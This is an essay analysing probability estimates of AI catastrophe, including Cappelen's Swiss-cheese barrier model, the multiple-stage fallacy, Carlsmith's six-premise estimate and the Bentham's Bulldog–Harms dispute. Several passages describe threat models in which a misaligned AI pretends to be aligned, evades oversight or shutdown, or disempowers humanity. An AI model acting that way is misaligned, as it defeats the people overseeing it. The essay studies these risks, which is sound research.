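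A second argument of this form, from MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), is that AGI that is good at science and engineering would have many advantages over humans, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough for it to outperform them quickly. Someone who doubts this must expect every advantage to fall short. A single obstacle, such as a limit on what current training methods can produce, could remove several advantages at once, which makes that outcome more likely than if the advantages were independent. If five independent advantages each have a 40% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 92%. If each chance is instead 70% on one worldview and 10% on another, with the worldviews equally likely and the advantages independent within each, the chance is 70%.

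Arguments with many routes to the same result still keep much of their force. The chance that at least one route works can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route, which is 40% in this example, and the other routes usually raise it.

### Layers of defence

Safety engineers often picture protection against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Cappelen and colleagues apply this picture to AI with four barriers, any one of which would save humanity:

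- a technical plateau, in which the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI;
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research;
- alignment, in which powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people;
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

Destruction requires all four barriers to fail, so the paper multiplies their chances of failure. It covers the next few thousand years and counts either near-extinction or a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction. The next table gives the paper's five illustrative profiles. Each percentage under a barrier is the chance that the barrier works if all the earlier ones have failed.

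| Profile | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the last profile as overconfident and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

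The paper's formula is the chain rule, so it is correct however the barriers are related. The paper recognises that survival depends on whether the holes are independent, and describes the challenges facing the four barriers as "structurally independent". But two barriers with different challenges can still tend to fail together if something, such as very fast progress, would make both challenges harder to meet. The paper itself notes that the last two barriers overlap, since AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

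Its table also shows how large the error can be when a reader averages each barrier's odds before multiplying. A reader split evenly between the pessimist and the strong optimist gives each barrier, taken alone, a 50% chance of working. The moderate optimist gives the same odds, and multiplying them yields a 6.25% chance that all four barriers fail. But averaging the pessimist's 65.6% and the strong optimist's 0.01% gives 32.8%, more than five times as much. For this reader, each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. The first barrier has a 50% chance of failing, and if each earlier barrier has failed, the chances for the next three should be 82%, 89% and 90%. For the moderate optimist, the chance stays at 50% even after three failures.

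Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a smaller correction by asking how one barrier might rely on another. The best way to oversee powerful AI may well be to use other AI, but that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi starts with someone who has no idea whether oversight will work and so gives it a 50% chance. He divides that chance equally between methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second half remains, so oversight has a 25% chance of working and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which works by banning the research, raises the risk to 10.4%.

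Grossi accepts that none of this changes the formula. Cappelen and colleagues had already asked how likely oversight is to work *supposing* that alignment has failed, so he is disputing their answer of 50%. The exact size of his correction depends on treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence to favour any of them, a principle he admits is controversial. His underlying point doesn't depend on this principle. If some forms of oversight rely on aligned AI, the failure of alignment should lower a forecaster's confidence in oversight, even if she has no doubt about which worldview is right.

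He also describes how an early accident could make things worse. Governments respond by attempting a ban, and money for AI research dries up. The ban then fails, and powerful AI arrives anyway, built largely by other AI. People now have out-of-date methods for controlling it, so trying to put up one barrier has weakened another. In the more hopeful story, the accident leads to a ban that holds. A forecaster who is sure that accidents provoke a response may therefore still not know whether that response makes the later steps more or less likely.

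Some evidence exists about which safety methods would fail together, but it consists of judgements, not measurements. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or AI systems that pretend to be aligned. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are three of the cheapest techniques, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. For instance, all three might fail if judging work is not much easier than producing it. Some other pairs complement each other better. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, might expose an AI that is pretending to be aligned, while methods that read and edit a model's internal representations don't rely on a judge. But both remain vulnerable if systems trained to behave well stop doing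 so in new situations. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call "highly exploratory", suggests that a developer who combines the three cheap techniques gets much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would imply.

In a commentary on the four-barrier model, Dung also objects that it may leave out ways to survive, such as a world where many powerful AI systems keep one another in check, even though some or all of them have goals that conflict with humanity's. He concludes that the method gives an upper bound on the risk, while a list of steps to disaster, like Carlsmith's, gives a lower bound because it may omit other routes. He therefore recommends using both. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle and are happy to add his example as a fifth way to survive, but they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much.

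Dung's two bounds are reliable only if forecasters get the conditional probabilities right. Both methods multiply the chances of things that must all happen for disaster to occur, so when the steps or failures are positively dependent, multiplying unconditional averages makes both results too low. The lower bound is still valid but less informative, while the upper bound may be too low to be an upper bound at all. The reader split between the pessimist and the strong optimist would conclude that the risk is at most 6.25%, when her own beliefs put it at 32.8%.

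## The multiple-stage fallacy objection

The best-known objection to estimates like Carlsmith's began with an election forecast. In August 2015, Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for US president. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages that Trump would have to get through. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

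By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures of 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote about the mismatch on Facebook and called the error behind it the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster commits it by listing the stages leading to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number. The Arbital entry warns that people can make almost any claim look improbable this way, including ones that turn out to be true.

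### What the early stages should have taught

Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump he knew in August trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should instead have supposed that Trump had won the early contests, considered what he would learn from those wins about Trump and the party, and then estimated his chances in the later stages.

Sam Wang, who ran the forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, says in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* that commitment to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely determine the nominee, made it hard to accept the polls pointing to Trump. The theory works like a worldview because, if it is true, every stage is harder for a candidate the insiders dislike.

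Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 is 80% confident in this theory, which gives Trump a 40% chance at each stage. She puts the other 20% on the idea that voters can overrule the insiders, which gives him a 90% chance at each stage. Her average for every stage is 50%, the same as Silver's figure, but her beliefs give Trump an 11% chance of the nomination. If he passes four stages, her confidence that voters can overrule the insiders should rise from 20% to 86%, and her probability that he passes the last two should be 72%. The example shows that someone could have given Trump a 50% chance at each stage in August and still agreed with the markets in March. Its numbers are made up to resemble the real ones, so it doesn't show what Silver believed.

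Silver did raise his estimate of Trump's chances by more than his stage-by-stage calculation implied. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) recalls that his figure had reached 12 or 13% by late January, just before voting began. Trump had survived two stages by then, and a 50% chance of surviving each of the remaining four would have implied only 6%. MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver writing that May that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

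One election can't show that the original 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. Trump's nomination favours a forecaster who said 12% over one who said 2% by six to one, which is useful evidence but not proof. Yudkowsky allows that a low figure in advance might not have been crazy, but he criticises the 25% that Silver's method implied for the last two stages.

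Even that comparison is slightly unfair to Silver. In March the traders knew not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also how comfortably he had passed them and which rivals were left. A forecaster in August had to average over all the ways he might get that far, including narrow escapes, so a reasonable conditional probability could have been below 75%. It is harder to explain a probability as low as 25%, which is what a forecaster would give if they learned nothing from the four wins.

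### Several errors under one name

Arbital's entry describes several mistakes. A forecaster may multiply unconditional probabilities. She may try to condition on the earlier stages but update too little, because people find it hard to learn as much from an imagined surprise as from a real one. She may overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the listed stages. Or she may give every stage a middling probability, so that each extra stage pushes the product closer to zero. The entry adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

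Hidden worldviews can explain why people fail to condition on earlier stages or update too little, but not the other mistakes. These two failures distort the estimate only when the stages depend on one another, as they do when a worldview affects them all.

Overlooking alternative routes makes the estimate too low even when the steps are independent. Three independent steps at 60% each give 21.6%. But suppose that when the second step fails, another route around it is open half the time. The chance of getting past that step is then 80%, and the correct answer is 28.8%. Silver's last stage may be a real example. Trump won enough delegates during the fifth stage that there was no fight at the convention, and Arbital lists this as a neglected alternative. Yudkowsky's original post, written during the race, said that neglected alternatives didn't seem critical in Silver's case.

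Giving middling probabilities to likely steps also makes the final estimate too low when the steps are independent. If six independent steps are each 95% likely, they all come true 74% of the time. A forecaster who is unwilling to go above 80% for any of them will get at most 26%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially prone to this. The market price in March implied about 90% for one of Trump's two remaining stages and 80% for the other. Without a market, he says, anyone who gave those numbers would have sounded overconfident.

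A preference for middling probabilities can make the final estimate too high as well as too low. If six independent steps each have a 10% chance, all six happen one time in a million, and a forecaster who rounds each up to 30% gets an answer more than 700 times too high. The objection therefore applies only to an argument whose steps really are likely, and a critic who raises it needs to say which steps should have higher probabilities and why.

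The mistakes can reinforce one another, because positive dependence raises the conditional probabilities of later steps towards the high numbers that cautious people avoid. For the forecaster whose five steps were each 90% likely on the fast worldview and 30% likely on the gradual one, the correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. If she understands conditioning but refuses to go above 75% for any step, she will get 19% instead of 29.6%.

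Yudkowsky advised against ever using this style of reasoning. But a commenter on a repost of his essay pointed out that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" could mean either that breaking a forecast into stages is itself a fallacy, or only that people often make certain mistakes when they do it. People do make these mistakes, but none of them follows from multiplying the stages' probabilities.

### The objection to Carlsmith's estimate

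Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection when he published his estimate, and his paper lists three related sources of bias. Forecasters may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, so the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final estimate. And the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. He accepts this last point, which is why he calls his figure a lower bound.

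Carlsmith also defends using several premises, because compressing an argument into very few, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things must all be true. A direct forecast of catastrophe avoids errors in conditional probabilities, but it doesn't prompt the forecaster to notice, for example, that people may have little reason to build the dangerous systems. He also notes that finding a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

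In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three in Carlsmith's shorter version. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

The numbers support this suspicion only weakly. Carlsmith's six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, so he wasn't just writing 50% each time. His three-premise version also comes to about 5%, whereas a forecaster who habitually chose middling probabilities would have got a much higher answer from three premises than from six. But he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his versions consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

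Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that six premises would give him a lower answer, wrote down the first numbers that came to mind, and got 69%. These are one person's quick figures, but splitting the argument lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the effect.

Soares also thinks the steps are correlated. If one or two surprising stages from a list that somebody wrote in advance actually happen, he argues, some underlying force probably makes the remaining stages likely too. He sees the same mistake in Silver's forecast. He suggests a more specific connection between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps. He thinks an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage but be unable to kill everyone only within a narrow range of capability, so damage on that scale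 would usually mean that much worse was coming. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his figure for the fifth step to reflect a stronger correlation.

Carlsmith answered more broadly that a good argument should turn any shared cause into a premise. If Trump's chances depend on whether he is a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate the probability that he is one, while allowing that he could win even if he isn't. For AI, the possible shared causes Carlsmith listed included a fast or concentrated rise in capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general".

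In the Yudkowsky example, Carlsmith saw little connection in the world itself between how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI arrives and how well society responds. A forecaster's beliefs about the three can still be correlated, just as one late bus made the visitor expect another. If AI arrives early, the forecaster should put more trust in anyone who predicted early arrival, hard alignment and a poor response.

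Carlsmith also argues that some predictions do need to be broken into steps. His example is a forecast that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying small probabilities is clearly right here. But he notes that if you did win the lottery as predicted, you should start to wonder whether the forecaster has some strange foresight.

Two other reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both later helped write *AI 2027*, raised related worries. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on getting warning shots, or was at least correlated with it, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. A forecaster who expects no useful warnings has a reason to raise the probabilities of several of Carlsmith's steps at once. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the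 overall risk at 65%. The 21-point difference could reflect catastrophes that don't fit the premises, distrust of the multiplication, or both.

Lifland was more concerned about the size of the individual numbers. He argued that safety requires that none of the many companies and governments able to build an AI system that would disempower humanity ever deploys one, whereas a list of steps to catastrophe leads readers to ask about some particular system. If universal restraint is hard to achieve, some steps deserve very high probabilities, which people hesitate to give because such numbers feel overconfident. This criticism would hold even if the steps were independent. Lifland's six numbers multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 35–40%. Carlsmith replied that a forecast of whether things go well overall would be too broad, because it would have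 to cover human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that his report could have put more stress on reaching a state in which nobody deploys such systems.

Carlsmith also disagreed with his critics about how much risk the premises leave out. He thought they leave out little. In his replies to Soares, he explained that nearly any power-seeking catastrophe would involve a trillion dollars of damage and a general loss of human power, so it would meet most of his premises anyway. The main exceptions he saw were cases where the incentives to build the systems are weak, or where alignment is easy but people still fail at it.

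To guard against framing effects, Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and got a 95% chance of survival. Soares objected that this was the same argument in reverse. Survival requires only one of the six premises to fail, so probabilities near 50% push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. He thought a better check would be to list things that must all go right. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If someone gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

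Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. For instance, a competent field might solve a hard problem, or a mediocre field might solve an easy one. Comparing the two kinds of list is still useful, because positive dependence makes the product of averages too low in both. If a forecaster gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from one list and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other, almost three-quarters of the probability is unaccounted for. Either her lists leave out some routes to catastrophe or survival, or at least one of her products is wrong.

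### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman listed the things that could go wrong, estimated the probability of each, and concluded that revival was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

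In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned every estimate on nothing earlier having gone wrong, and had said so in a footnote. For example, social collapse would probably cause his cryonics organisation to fail too, so his figure for the organisation's failure covered only cases in which society survives. He had also looked for alternative routes, but gave the main one, physical revival instead of a computer simulation of the brain, less than a 0.1% chance of working. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen a threshold for signing up before he did the calculation.

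He conceded two points. First, his original version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. This is exactly how middling probabilities for many stages distort an estimate, and he corrected it in a later version. Second, he agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. He had tried to do this in places, reasoning for example that if technology could simulate a person's brain, computers would probably be cheap, so the cost of running the simulation was unlikely to be the obstacle.

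One commenter on the repost doubted that anybody could do this for a list of about thirty problems. Kaufman's numbers gave roughly a 3% chance that his body would be frozen and kept properly. The commenter argued that if this did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and nearly all the remaining dangers would then be smaller. A worldview in which cryonics succeeds therefore affects the whole list, which a forecaster who works through the list one line at a time can easily miss.

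Kaufman also argued more generally that two examples, Silver's and his own, can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. As a counterexample, he said that companies often estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, by multiplying the rates for each step. He judged these estimates imperfect but much better than guessing the final rate. Another commenter reported that someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, remembered its best forecasters breaking questions down all the time.

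The business example supports multiplying the probabilities of the steps more than it supports the probabilities used in an AI forecast. When a company measures how many customers pay after filling a basket, it counts only people who have filled one, so the rate is already conditional. Forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot count how many worlds that reached step 4 went on to step 5, so they have to imagine having reached step 4 and estimate the rate from there.

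The same argument came up again in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a review, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the path to catastrophe into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% risk. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods then fail as well, a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that such agents could kill or disempower everyone if nothing stops them.

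Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. Harms answered that a forecaster who says this can still commit the fallacy. He objected in particular to the use of general uncertainty to justify the estimate for each step, and showed that the same habit can produce high risk estimates as easily as low ones. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year she knows little about, will conclude that extinction is 63% likely.

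The two stages about alignment are the obvious place to look for a missed update. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog had hoped, so the sophisticated methods are more likely to fail too. He gives both a 30% chance of failing. He may have conditioned properly and still think the later methods are so much better that they would succeed 70% of the time even on a harder problem. But if he raised their chance of failing to 60% and left his other figures alone, his estimate would double to 5.2%.

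## The reply that conditional probabilities already contain the dependence

A forecaster accused of ignoring the correlation between her steps can point out that the chain rule holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. Correct conditional probabilities therefore always multiply to the right answer.

The proof takes one line. The probability of B given A is, by definition, the probability of both divided by the probability of A. For three steps, the product is therefore:

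P(A) × [P(A and B) ÷ P(A)] × [P(A, B and C) ÷ P(A and B)] = P(A, B and C)

Each division cancels the probability before it, so only the probability of all three steps remains. The proof holds for any correlation between the steps, including perfect dependence. For example, suppose an old box of ten matches is equally likely to have stayed dry, in which case every match will light, or got soaked, in which case none will. The first match has a 50% chance of lighting. If it lights, the box is dry and the other nine are certain to light too. Multiplying 50% by 100% nine times gives 50%, the correct chance that all ten light. Multiplying ten unconditional chances of 50% would give about one in a thousand.

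So finding a common cause behind several steps does not by itself show that an estimate is too low. Fast progress may well affect most of Carlsmith's premises, but his figure for the fifth premise is already conditional on the first four being true. A critic who raises his 5% to allow for correlation, without showing that any of his conditional figures is wrong, may be counting the correlation twice. Yudkowsky's side accepts the mathematics, and the Arbital entry itself says to multiply conditional probabilities.

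### What correct conditioning involves

To state a conditional probability, a forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps came true, which can be done in two ways. *Electability update* (2016), a blog post about that year's US presidential race, quotes a suggestion that most people judge a candidate's "electability" by assuming that voters' views of the candidate will stay the same. A conditional probability concerns a world in which those views have changed enough for the candidate to win the primary. The post defends using the conditional probability to advise friends who wanted Trump nominated because they thought he would then lose to a Democrat. If he won the nomination, he would probably have turned out to be more popular than those friends supposed.

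A forecaster can make the electability mistake about AI by picturing today's world, adding a trillion dollars of damage (step 4), and asking whether things would get worse. To apply the chain rule correctly, she has to consider the worlds where that damage would happen, including the companies, governments and AI systems that would have allowed it.

For someone unsure between worldviews, there is an exact rule for doing this. After supposing a step true, she multiplies each worldview's weight by the probability that worldview gave the step, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. With the symbols used earlier, where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of two steps on worldview k:

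new weight of worldview k = wₖpₖ ÷ p̄

Her probability for the second step is the average of the qₖ under these new weights. That works out as:

P(second step | first step) = Σ wₖpₖqₖ ÷ p̄ = q̄ + Cov(p, q) ÷ p̄

The conditional probability therefore already includes the covariance that the product of averages leaves out. In the two-step example, the covariance adds 0.09 ÷ 0.6, or 15 percentage points, to the 60% average, which gives the same 75% as before.

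With more steps, the updates are easiest to track as odds. Each step is three times as likely under the fast worldview as under the gradual one (90% against 30%), so each step that comes true triples the odds in favour of the fast worldview. The table shows the forecaster's position just before each step, assuming all earlier steps have come true.

| Step | Odds, fast to gradual | Confidence in the fast worldview | Probability of this step | Running product |
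|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

The running product matches the average of products in every row. By the fifth step, the forecaster should be nearly certain of a worldview she initially thought was 50% likely.

How much she learns about which worldview is right depends on the ratio between the step's probabilities under each, not on how likely the step was overall. If the first step had been 95% likely under both worldviews, she would have learned nothing about which was right when it came true. If it had been 90% likely under one and 80% under the other, the odds would have moved only from 1:1 to 9:8.

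Suppose the forecaster understands all this but moves each later figure only halfway from 60% to its correct value. Her numbers are 60%, 67.5%, 72%, 74% and 75%, which multiply to about 16%. None is wrong by more than 15 percentage points, and each would look reasonable to a reader. But the final estimate is little more than half of the 29.6% her beliefs imply.

### When the later numbers stay level

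The reply is mathematically correct, so the remaining question is whether the numbers forecasters state include this reweighting. The numbers alone are only limited evidence of whether they do.

If someone gives five steps 60% each and calls the figures conditional, a reader should be suspicious, because she seems to have supposed the earlier steps true without learning anything from them. But later steps may be less likely to begin with, and this can cancel the rise that comes from reweighting the worldviews. For example, a forecaster might find the fast and gradual worldviews equally likely and think each step three times as likely on the fast one. If her unconditional probabilities for the steps were 60%, 48%, 43%, 41% and 40%, her conditional probabilities would all be 60%, and she would be right to multiply them to get 7.8%.

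A more useful test is to ask her for the probability of the fourth step both with and without supposing that the first three have happened. If she says 60% each time, she is treating the first three as irrelevant to the fourth. She may have a good reason, but she needs to give it. If she says 41% without the supposition and 60% with it, she has updated on the first three steps, even though her published estimate shows only the same figure for each step.

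Correct conditional probabilities can also fall. Suppose an AI developer has fixed three dangerous faults, each only after it caused trouble. A forecaster should then assign a higher probability to a later step in which the developer repairs a fault, and a lower probability to one in which it prevents the next fault. Carlsmith's conditional figures go up and down, and nobody could tell from the sequence alone whether he had updated enough.

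Rising figures also don't prove that a forecaster has updated enough. The person who moved only halfway had rising figures, and so would a forecaster who conditioned each step on only the one just before it. In the five-step example, she would give 60% for the first step and 75% for each of the others, because one true step is always the same amount of evidence. The product is 19%. At the fifth step, she updates only on the fourth being true, when she should update on all four earlier steps.

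### Learning from people whose reasoning you can't follow

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, accepts the chain rule but argues that multiplying the stages' probabilities still gives answers that are systematically too low. It attributes this mainly to people underestimating how much the earlier stages should change their minds about the later ones, and plays down the objection that the method neglects alternative routes. Its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

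This happens partly because very general beliefs shape several estimates at once. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life will tend to think both that alignment is hard (Carlsmith's step 3) and that AI could take over quickly (step 5). Someone who thinks society copes badly with strong incentives to do harm will give higher estimates for steps 2 and 4. A forecaster who supposes that a step she doubted has come true can easily change her mind about that step without revising the general belief that made her doubt it.

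The post offers a small piece of evidence from Carlsmith's reviewers. In 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. If each pair were independently as likely to be positive as negative, a result this strong would occur about 0.4% of the time. But the pairs aren't independent, because they share premises, and the calculation had to spread Soares's three probabilities over six premises. The post tells readers to place almost no trust in the result. Even a firm result would show only that people who are pessimistic about one premise are usually pessimistic about others. Each reviewer might still have conditioned perfectly when giving these conditional probabilities.

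The harder argument in *Multiple stages of fallacy* applies even to a forecaster who has allowed for all her own general beliefs. People usually estimate the risk of AI catastrophe because someone else disagrees with them about it. If the steps she doubted happen, that is evidence against her worldview and also a reason to trust the person who expected them. She should then take that person's views on the remaining steps more seriously, even if she has no idea how they were reached.

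The post compares this to trading shares. If you lose money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, you should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing on Thursday, even if you had a separate reason for each trade and have learned nothing new about how to value Boeing. You have learned that the market's prices are more reliable than your own judgment, so you defer to them. Deferring is much easier for a trader, who can see Thursday's price, than for a forecaster, who has to imagine what somebody else's model would predict and then believe that prediction.

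Carlsmith had made a similar point in reply to Soares, saying that if AI arrives early, people should put more trust in anyone who predicted it. The post goes further and argues that this trust should sometimes override the forecaster's own reasoning about the later steps.

It supports the argument with a result about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and improves those probabilities over time. Suppose a fairly simple procedure produces an endless series of statements, all consistent with the reasoner's axioms. As the series goes on, the reasoner comes to trust the procedure. Its probability for the next statement, given that all the previous ones are true, approaches 100%, whatever probabilities it first gave the individual statements.

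A version of the same idea needs no special theory. If you think there's a 2% chance that everything a source predicts is true, you must also think there's at least a 2% chance that its first hundred predictions are all true. But if you gave each new prediction only a 90% chance after seeing all the earlier ones succeed, the product of those probabilities would fall below 2% by the 38th prediction. So your conditional probabilities have to rise towards certainty as its predictions keep coming true.

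These results are about long series, but lists of steps to catastrophe are short. With only five or six steps, the estimate depends a good deal on how much the forecaster trusts the other person at the start. A forecaster might, on her own worldview, give each of five steps a 20% chance, independently of the others. She might also give a 5% chance that a more worried colleague, who puts every step at 90%, has the better picture. Her conditional probabilities should then be 24%, 33%, 56%, 78% and 87%, for a joint probability of 3.0%. Her own view alone would give 0.03%, so almost all of the risk she should report comes from the colleague's view, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

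She can do this calculation without following the colleague's reasoning. She needs his probabilities and some idea of how far to trust him, and can then treat his view as one more worldview. So the chain rule already covers the case raised in the argument about deference, but forecasters are likely to forget this worldview because they can't reason from it themselves.

The colleague should get only limited credit for predicting the steps correctly. If the forecaster also expected a step, his having predicted it is no reason to prefer his judgement to hers. When there are many people to choose from, someone may also be right by luck. Thirty-two people could cover every combination of five yes-or-no outcomes, and one of them would be completely right without knowing anything. Before deferring to someone because the steps came true, the forecaster should ask how many others she would have deferred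 to if the steps had turned out differently, and divide her initial trust among all of them.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly, even when he says he has. Bentham's Bulldog defends his 2.6% estimate by contrasting it with Silver's estimate for Trump. He argues that if Trump had passed the first three stages, he would very probably have passed the rest, but that even if people build misaligned AI agents and get no warning, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He also points out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget that every part of a long argument has to be right.

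Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Bentham's Bulldog has avoided the most obvious errors. But he argues that Bentham's Bulldog still commits the fallacy. His evidence is the reasoning behind each number, which is more informative than the numbers themselves.

Harms's best example is the third stage, where ordinary training has failed to align the AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods then succeed, partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for the behaviour they want. But by this stage, reinforcement learning has already been tried and hasn't worked, so Harms objects that Bentham's Bulldog is counting the same reason for hope twice.

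How much this matters depends on why ordinary training failed. Suppose ordinary training fails 10% of the time if alignment is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. A 25% chance that alignment is hard then gives the 30% failure rate that Bentham's Bulldog expects. If ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard should rise to 75%. Methods that were no better than ordinary training would then fail 70% of the time, and the overall risk would be 6.0% instead of 2.6%.

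Bentham's Bulldog could still be right about the 30% if, for instance, the new methods always work when alignment is easy and work 60% of the time when it is hard. In that case he should have given them a 90% chance of working before he supposed that ordinary training had failed, and 70% afterwards. This view isn't absurd, since he expects AI systems to be able to help with alignment research for some years before they become dangerous, and he lists methods that go beyond ordinary training, such as building a lie detector for AI. But he doesn't say what probability he would have given the new methods without supposing that ordinary training had failed, so readers can't check whether he lowered it.

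It was also unclear what the earlier stage meant. Bentham's Bulldog used the term "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. Harms criticised that specific technique. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog seemed to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that this might undermine much of his criticism of the second stage, although another commenter thought the wider meaning didn't fit every passage.

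If the wider meaning is right, Bentham's Bulldog's 70% chance of success at the second stage is easier to defend, because it covers all current methods together rather than just one. But his third-stage estimate is then harder to defend, because it supposes that all those methods have failed, which leaves fewer reasons for hope. On the narrow meaning, other existing methods are still available at the third stage, and less of his case for that stage is counted twice. A forecaster needs to know exactly what a step includes to condition on it properly.

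Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages. With Bentham's Bulldog's estimates of 70% for each stage, the chance that alignment succeeds at one or the other is 91%. This figure follows mathematically from the two estimates, so anyone who would hesitate to say 91% has a reason to reconsider them.

Harms finds a similar slip at the last stage, where Bentham's Bulldog gives a 20% chance that even a superintelligent AI couldn't kill or disempower everyone. One reason he gives is that the AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. But he is already assuming at this stage that people haven't shut the AI down, either because they saw nothing alarming or because they didn't act on what they saw. Harms asks why being seen would then stop it. The objection is reasonable but has little effect on the estimate, which would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2% even if the AI were certain to succeed.

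Harms's treatment of the fourth stage is less convincing as a point about probability. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a misaligned AI would probably do something alarming before it could take over, and gives a 60% chance that people would then shut it down. Harms replies that five things would have to go right: the AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows one of Bentham's Bulldog's own sentences to point out that five 80% chances multiply to about one in three.

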